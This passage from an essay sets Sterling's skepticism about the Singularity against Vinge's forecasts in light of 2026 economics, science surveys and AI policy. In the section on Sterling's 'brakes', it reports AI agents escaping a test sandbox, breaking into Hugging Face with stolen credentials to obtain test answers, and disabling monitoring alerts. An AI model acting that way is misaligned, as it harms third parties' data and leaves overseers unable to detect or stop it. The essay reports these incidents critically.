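That was wrong about the 2020s. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence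 until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Institutions that are seldom alarmist have since expressed milder worries. In the same report that discussed bonds, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents.

Signing a statement requires very little of the signer, and no leading laboratory paused in 2023. But the signatures show that the fear had spread well beyond science fiction readers. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all signed the extinction statement while racing to build more powerful AI. Sterling's list has no category for people who fear a technology but build it anyway, often arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build it first.

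Voters have been more of an obstacle than signatories, at least locally. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to CNBC's count (Political Wire, November 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, November 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Many of these voters may belong to Sterling's first group, the people who neither know nor care about the Singularity. They can still block a data center in their town, although the company can then try another town. Sterling complained in 2004 that water networks had not kept up with computer networks, but he did not foresee that people would vote against data centers because of their water use.

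### Relinquishment

Sterling had some sympathy with the resistance. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. This worry is in some tension with his claim that the Singularity had no business model, because industries form around things people will pay for.

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) for relinquishment, which meant that people would stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge altogether. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He took encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons.

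Vinge objected that a ban only lets someone else build the technology first. The history of biological weapons partly supports him. The United States renounced them in 1969 and most countries later joined a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons program. Even so, most governments appear to have kept their promise, and the Soviet cheating did not force the United States to resume its own program. AI is harder to ban because improvements in it have ready customers, whereas biological weapons bring in no revenue and are of doubtful use in battle.

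Vinge did not conclude that policy was useless. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off but nobody can stop, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions." In 2010 he also disputed the title of Joy's essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us." He argued that machines might always depend on living things for some of what they lack, and that even if they didn't, they would have reason to keep humans around as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. That is a reason to hope for a good outcome, but it doesn't much help a government decide what to permit.

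### Three brakes

Sterling asked what a society could do if it decided to slow the Singularity down, though he did not predict that anyone would. His three answers become more obviously satirical as they go on.

His first suggestion was a "Relinquishment Nobel." Scientists would win prestige for responsible restraint and lose it for dangerous discoveries. Something close to this prize already existed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, though the project finished the bomb without him. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. In AI, the highest honors still go mainly to discovery. Hinton has used his fame to warn about AI, but he shared the 2024 physics prize for work that made modern neural networks possible. Hassabis shared that year's chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of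 proteins.

AI companies sometimes practice restraint. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They limited what they published, but they did not promise to stop building models that can make such discoveries. Each company had found weaknesses separately, so if one had declined to do the work, the other would still have had results, much as Vinge would have expected.

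Sterling's second idea was to destroy the prestige of science by commercializing it, so that researchers became "put-upon Dilberts and top-secret mandarins." (Dilbert is the miserable office engineer of a comic strip.) Companies have taken over much of the most advanced AI research, and the cryptography statement fits his description of top-secret mandarins fairly well. But commercialization has sped up the research by giving researchers far more computing power than universities could afford. Researchers have also kept their prestige, since mathematicians now argue over who deserves credit for results that companies' models helped to produce. Sterling conceded that commercialized science would still be dangerous.

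The third brake was repression. If a Singularity technology leveled a few cities, Sterling said, the survivors might accept a world government that hunted down suspect technologies and the people who worked on them: "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity." The threats parody the language of the war on terror, including George W. Bush's promise in 2001 to bring enemies to justice or justice to enemies. The serious idea underneath the parody is that governments may do little until a disaster and then do far too much.

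Nothing on that scale has happened, but there has been a small warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, and concluded that they were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR judged in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

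The official response was a civil lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. Bonta alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. He wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. At one violation per incident, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, but the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more.

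OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If he is right that the problem is so widespread, Vinge's objection applies here too, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to carry on. The case could also frighten them into taking more care.

Lodurr had suggested a simpler way to stop a machine in *One for the Copper Tops*, writing that no good designer of industrial machinery would forget a kill switch. Bonta points to a difficulty with this. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is not the same as resisting a shutdown, but people who receive no alert may not know to use the switch.

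International efforts are at an earlier stage. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That deadline falls in November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher may well exist by then.

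## Would daily life stay ordinary?

Sterling expected much of life to feel ordinary even if superhuman AI arrived. He pointed out that technology had advanced unevenly and that people had poorly absorbed what they already had.

### Computer networks and water networks

Sterling said in 2004 that water networks had not kept up with computer networks, and that people in fact faced a shortage of water. His comparison counts against the idea that technology in general is accelerating.

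The contrast has grown since. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that American spending on data centers and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. After adjusting for construction costs, spending on new factories fell 22 percent in a year, and spending on offices and spending on warehouses each fell 13 percent. The data centers may be part of the reason. Furman explained that when an economy is already at full employment, extra spending pushes up interest rates, which discourages other kinds of building.

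The objection has little bearing on when superhuman intelligence will arrive, but it matters for what happens next. Vinge expected all progress to speed up so much that developments people had placed a million years away would probably happen within a century. That assumes faster thinking is enough, but scientists do experiments because they can't work everything out in their heads. If superhuman machines need experiments too, they will have to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set.

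Scientists who use AI provide some early evidence on this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Around 44 percent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments.

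DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, illustrates the problem with a laboratory that thinks of 10 promising candidates a month and can test 8. If AI raises the number of candidates to 100 but testing capacity rises only to 10, the laboratory tests 25 percent more and leaves 90 candidates waiting. That figure probably understates the gain, because the best 10 of 100 candidates should be better than all 10 from a list of 10. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Mihai Codreanu was optimistic that AI could help rank hypotheses, but said the study had not examined how good the hypotheses were. About half of the scientists also said AI pushed them toward safer projects, so they may not be choosing the most valuable ones.

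The survey has weaknesses. The scientists estimated their own savings, and Google sells AI. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers found participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A larger backlog doesn't mean fewer discoveries. More than 80 percent of the scientists thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years.

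The bottleneck also depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a newly designed protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. This helps explain why the most dramatic AI results of 2026 were proofs. But DeepTech深科技 reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of "proof indigestion," in which AI produces correct proofs faster than people can understand them and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

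How far this supports Sterling depends on what kind of superhuman machine arrives. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity," a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. A weakly superhuman scientist would spend most of its time waiting for experimental results. A strongly superhuman one might need far fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer. The survey is a reason to expect a slower aftermath than Vinge did, at least outside mathematics and software.

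### A glut of technical riches

Vinge expected a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" if superhuman intelligence never came, and Sterling said this sounded like a great description of the present. It was a good joke, but it doesn't count against Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would come. Nobody had built one by 2004, so Vinge could expect plenty of unabsorbed technology then whether or not one was coming.

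Vinge also meant more by the phrase than an excess of gadgets. He thought that if machines never woke up, people would probably see the result as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. He cited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would soon end, and noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset this prediction. The technical glut is therefore permanent, and Sterling would have had to show that progress was running out, which it clearly wasn't.

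The phrase does describe how people use AI in 2026 rather well, though. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing quickly. They judged that AI had affected productivity very little so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn.

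Furman estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. This figure measures the effect of the spending, not of anything the AI systems do. Furman took the amount by which spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, and entered it into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. He assumed that three-quarters of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to 0.6 percent.

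Furman left productivity out of the calculation. He believed AI was starting to raise it slightly, but called the signs "debatable and not large." He also warned that the calculation was only one model.

Americans have therefore spent a great deal on AI without yet getting much measurable output from using it. That is not unusual for an important technology. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners first had to rearrange the buildings around them. A glut can be temporary, and the 2026 figures can't show whether this one is.

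### Technological unemployment

Vinge expected "true technological unemployment" as the Singularity approached, and in 1993 he wrote as if it had already begun. American unemployment was about 7 percent then and 4.0 percent in November 2026.

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employment fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment went down because about 178,000 people left the labor force. The unemployment rate includes only people who are looking for work, so a translator who loses clients to AI and gives up looking would not be counted. The labor force shrank by a million over the year, though retirement and lower immigration could also explain that.

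Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that the economy can't create many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. But employers who badly need workers usually raise wages, and hourly wages had grown by 3 percent in a year, less than the 3.7 percent rise in prices.

The AI boom also supports employment for now. Furman estimated that data centers and the stock market boom together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, so without them the November rate might have been around 4.3 percent, which is still low. Carollo and colleagues called AI's effects on the labor market small and somewhat mixed.

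On employment, Sterling's expectation of ordinary life has so far held up better than Vinge's forecast of mass unemployment. But employment could stay high through years of AI improvement and then fall quickly, with little warning in the figures. An AI system that does half of an accountant's work makes the accountant more productive, while one that reliably does all of it can replace the accountant.

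### Life after a Singularity

Sterling expected life after a Singularity to be messy and mostly banal, and still to end in death. People wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything, and new Singularities would keep coming on different schedules.

Vinge could have accepted much of this. His four routes to superhuman intelligence could easily succeed at different times, and he imagined a messy aftermath. He thought humanity might die out. He also imagined larger minds using humanlike ones as components. Some of these components would be so devoted to their work that today they would be in a mental hospital.

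They differ more over pace. In an intelligence explosion, the later Singularities would soon come too quickly for anyone to get used to them, while Sterling's picture depends on gaps between them long enough for people to grow bored.

Vinge and Sterling also differ over death. Vinge thought that immortality might be achievable in the best case, though he worried that after a few thousand years a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop. Sterling may be right about death in the very long run, since accidents happen to everything. But few of today's readers would call a thousand-year life ordinary.

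The claim about banality is weaker than it looks, though it seems to contradict Vinge most directly. Vinge expected even the most radical ideas to become commonplace quickly as the Singularity approached, so a jaded public is consistent with both views. People can also find the world ordinary without understanding it or having any power over it. Rabbits that live beside an airport presumably find the planes ordinary. People might still find most days dull if they were to the machines roughly what rabbits are to people, which was Vinge's worry.

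Sterling introduced his list by saying, in Brand's paraphrase, that characterizing reality after a Singularity is "formally unthinkable," and then he characterized it. He was probably granting the believers' premise for a moment in order to reject it, though taken literally he contradicted himself. People can know general facts about a future whose details they can't predict. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on a particular day in January 2040, but it will probably be cold.

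If Sterling was inconsistent, so was Vinge, who described science fiction writers running into an "opaque wall across the future" and then offered several guesses about what was behind it.

The weakness in Sterling's list is that it relies on how people have behaved in the past. People have always been bored and muddled, so it is safe to predict that they will stay that way, but much less safe to predict the same of minds that nobody has met. The list works best if humans are still around and still running most of their own affairs, which Vinge doubted.

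### Altman's "gentle" Singularity

In June 2025, twenty-one years after the talk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the Singularity in terms close to Sterling's. He wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. People still died of disease, he noted, and those who had been amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

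Sterling and Altman both observed that radical change can feel ordinary, but they drew opposite conclusions. Sterling took this as a sign that the Singularity would turn out to be one more episode in history. Altman thought an enormous transformation would feel routine while it was happening, because people adapt to each step. He still expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time in some very important ways.

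Altman opens his post by claiming that humanity is "past the event horizon," the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. The image suits his argument better than Sterling's title suited Sterling's. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing unusual while crossing the horizon. An ordinary day is therefore poor evidence about which side of the horizon people are on, and Altman can't use the lack of drama to show that they have crossed it.

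Altman also has a commercial interest in the idea that people will adapt comfortably to his products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this part of the post in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that people are used to AI mainly because they ignore most of what it can do. The Federal Reserve economists' finding that most firms use AI little or not at all supports his explanation better than Altman's, because people who haven't tried AI haven't yet adapted to it.

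At least one of Altman's claims looks too high. He wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI had made them two or three times more productive. A scientist who saves seven hours of a 40-hour week, as in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues more than a year later, can do about 1.2 times as much work. This estimate leaves out work that would have been impossible without AI, so the true gain may be larger. A few scientists may well have doubled their output, but that isn't typical.

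Altman seems to be getting used to superintelligence before it exists. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he was thinking about what comes after it, the first time in more than a decade that he had considered a next thing.

### What Sterling said later

In 2013, Sterling told readers of Edge not to worry about a Singularity. The arrival of chatbots did not change his mind at first. In the Newsweek essay *IT'S HERE!*, Sterling (2023) compared the excitement over AI to Mardi Gras, the carnival before Lent. He advised readers to enjoy the party but expect penance and remorse afterward. According to the essay's introduction, "disillusionment, mature regret" and new monsters of people's own creation would follow. He treated some fears about AI as folklore that helps people decide how to feel, not as predictions.

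Sterling's forecast had no date, so it can't be wrong yet. By December 2026, the Lent he predicted had not come for the companies, whose revenue and spending had grown enormously. But some people had soured on AI's output. In *State of the World 2025*, an online conversation with the writer Jon Lebkowsky, Sterling said that before the 2020s he had never thought it likely that people would see the output of advanced AI as "slop," the common word for worthless AI-generated text and pictures. He knew people who made money from slop but nobody who seemed happy that it existed. He blamed business practices rather than the technology, and pointed out that Demis Hassabis had not won a Nobel Prize for slop.

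This is a kind of disillusionment, but it came during the carnival and did not end it. People can despise much of what AI produces and still use AI every day.

Sterling made a larger admission a year later in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky*. He said that he had expected a future of falling population but had not anticipated "at all" a world full of machines that could hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes. He still called them statistical parrots and "not remotely human." He wrote that the trend was so strange that it felt "more like a collective hallucination," and that people might wake up one year and find they had been in Centralia all along. Centralia is a Pennsylvania town that emptied after a fire started in the coal mines beneath it in the 1960s. Sterling noted that it is now mostly weeds turning into forest.

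The admission matters because it concerns a kind of ability that his earlier skepticism left out. In 2013, he argued that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. That may still be true, but a machine can evidently hold a conversation and tell a joke without being self-aware, or at least without anyone settling whether it is.

Calling AI a hallucination recalls Sterling's 2004 talk, in which he used LSD as a precedent. The description is fair to how some people talk about AI, but it fits the results that came later in 2026 less well, because a computer-checked proof remains valid whether or not people are still excited about AI.

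Two days after the hallucination post, Sterling was discussing AI as a practical problem for designers. Programmers who tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were announcing that they must stop typing software and become designers and "branding visionaries." If a company could build a product in ten days, he joked, its main task was to get people to like slop and not panic when they saw it. He added that AI systems could write quite a good parody of him.
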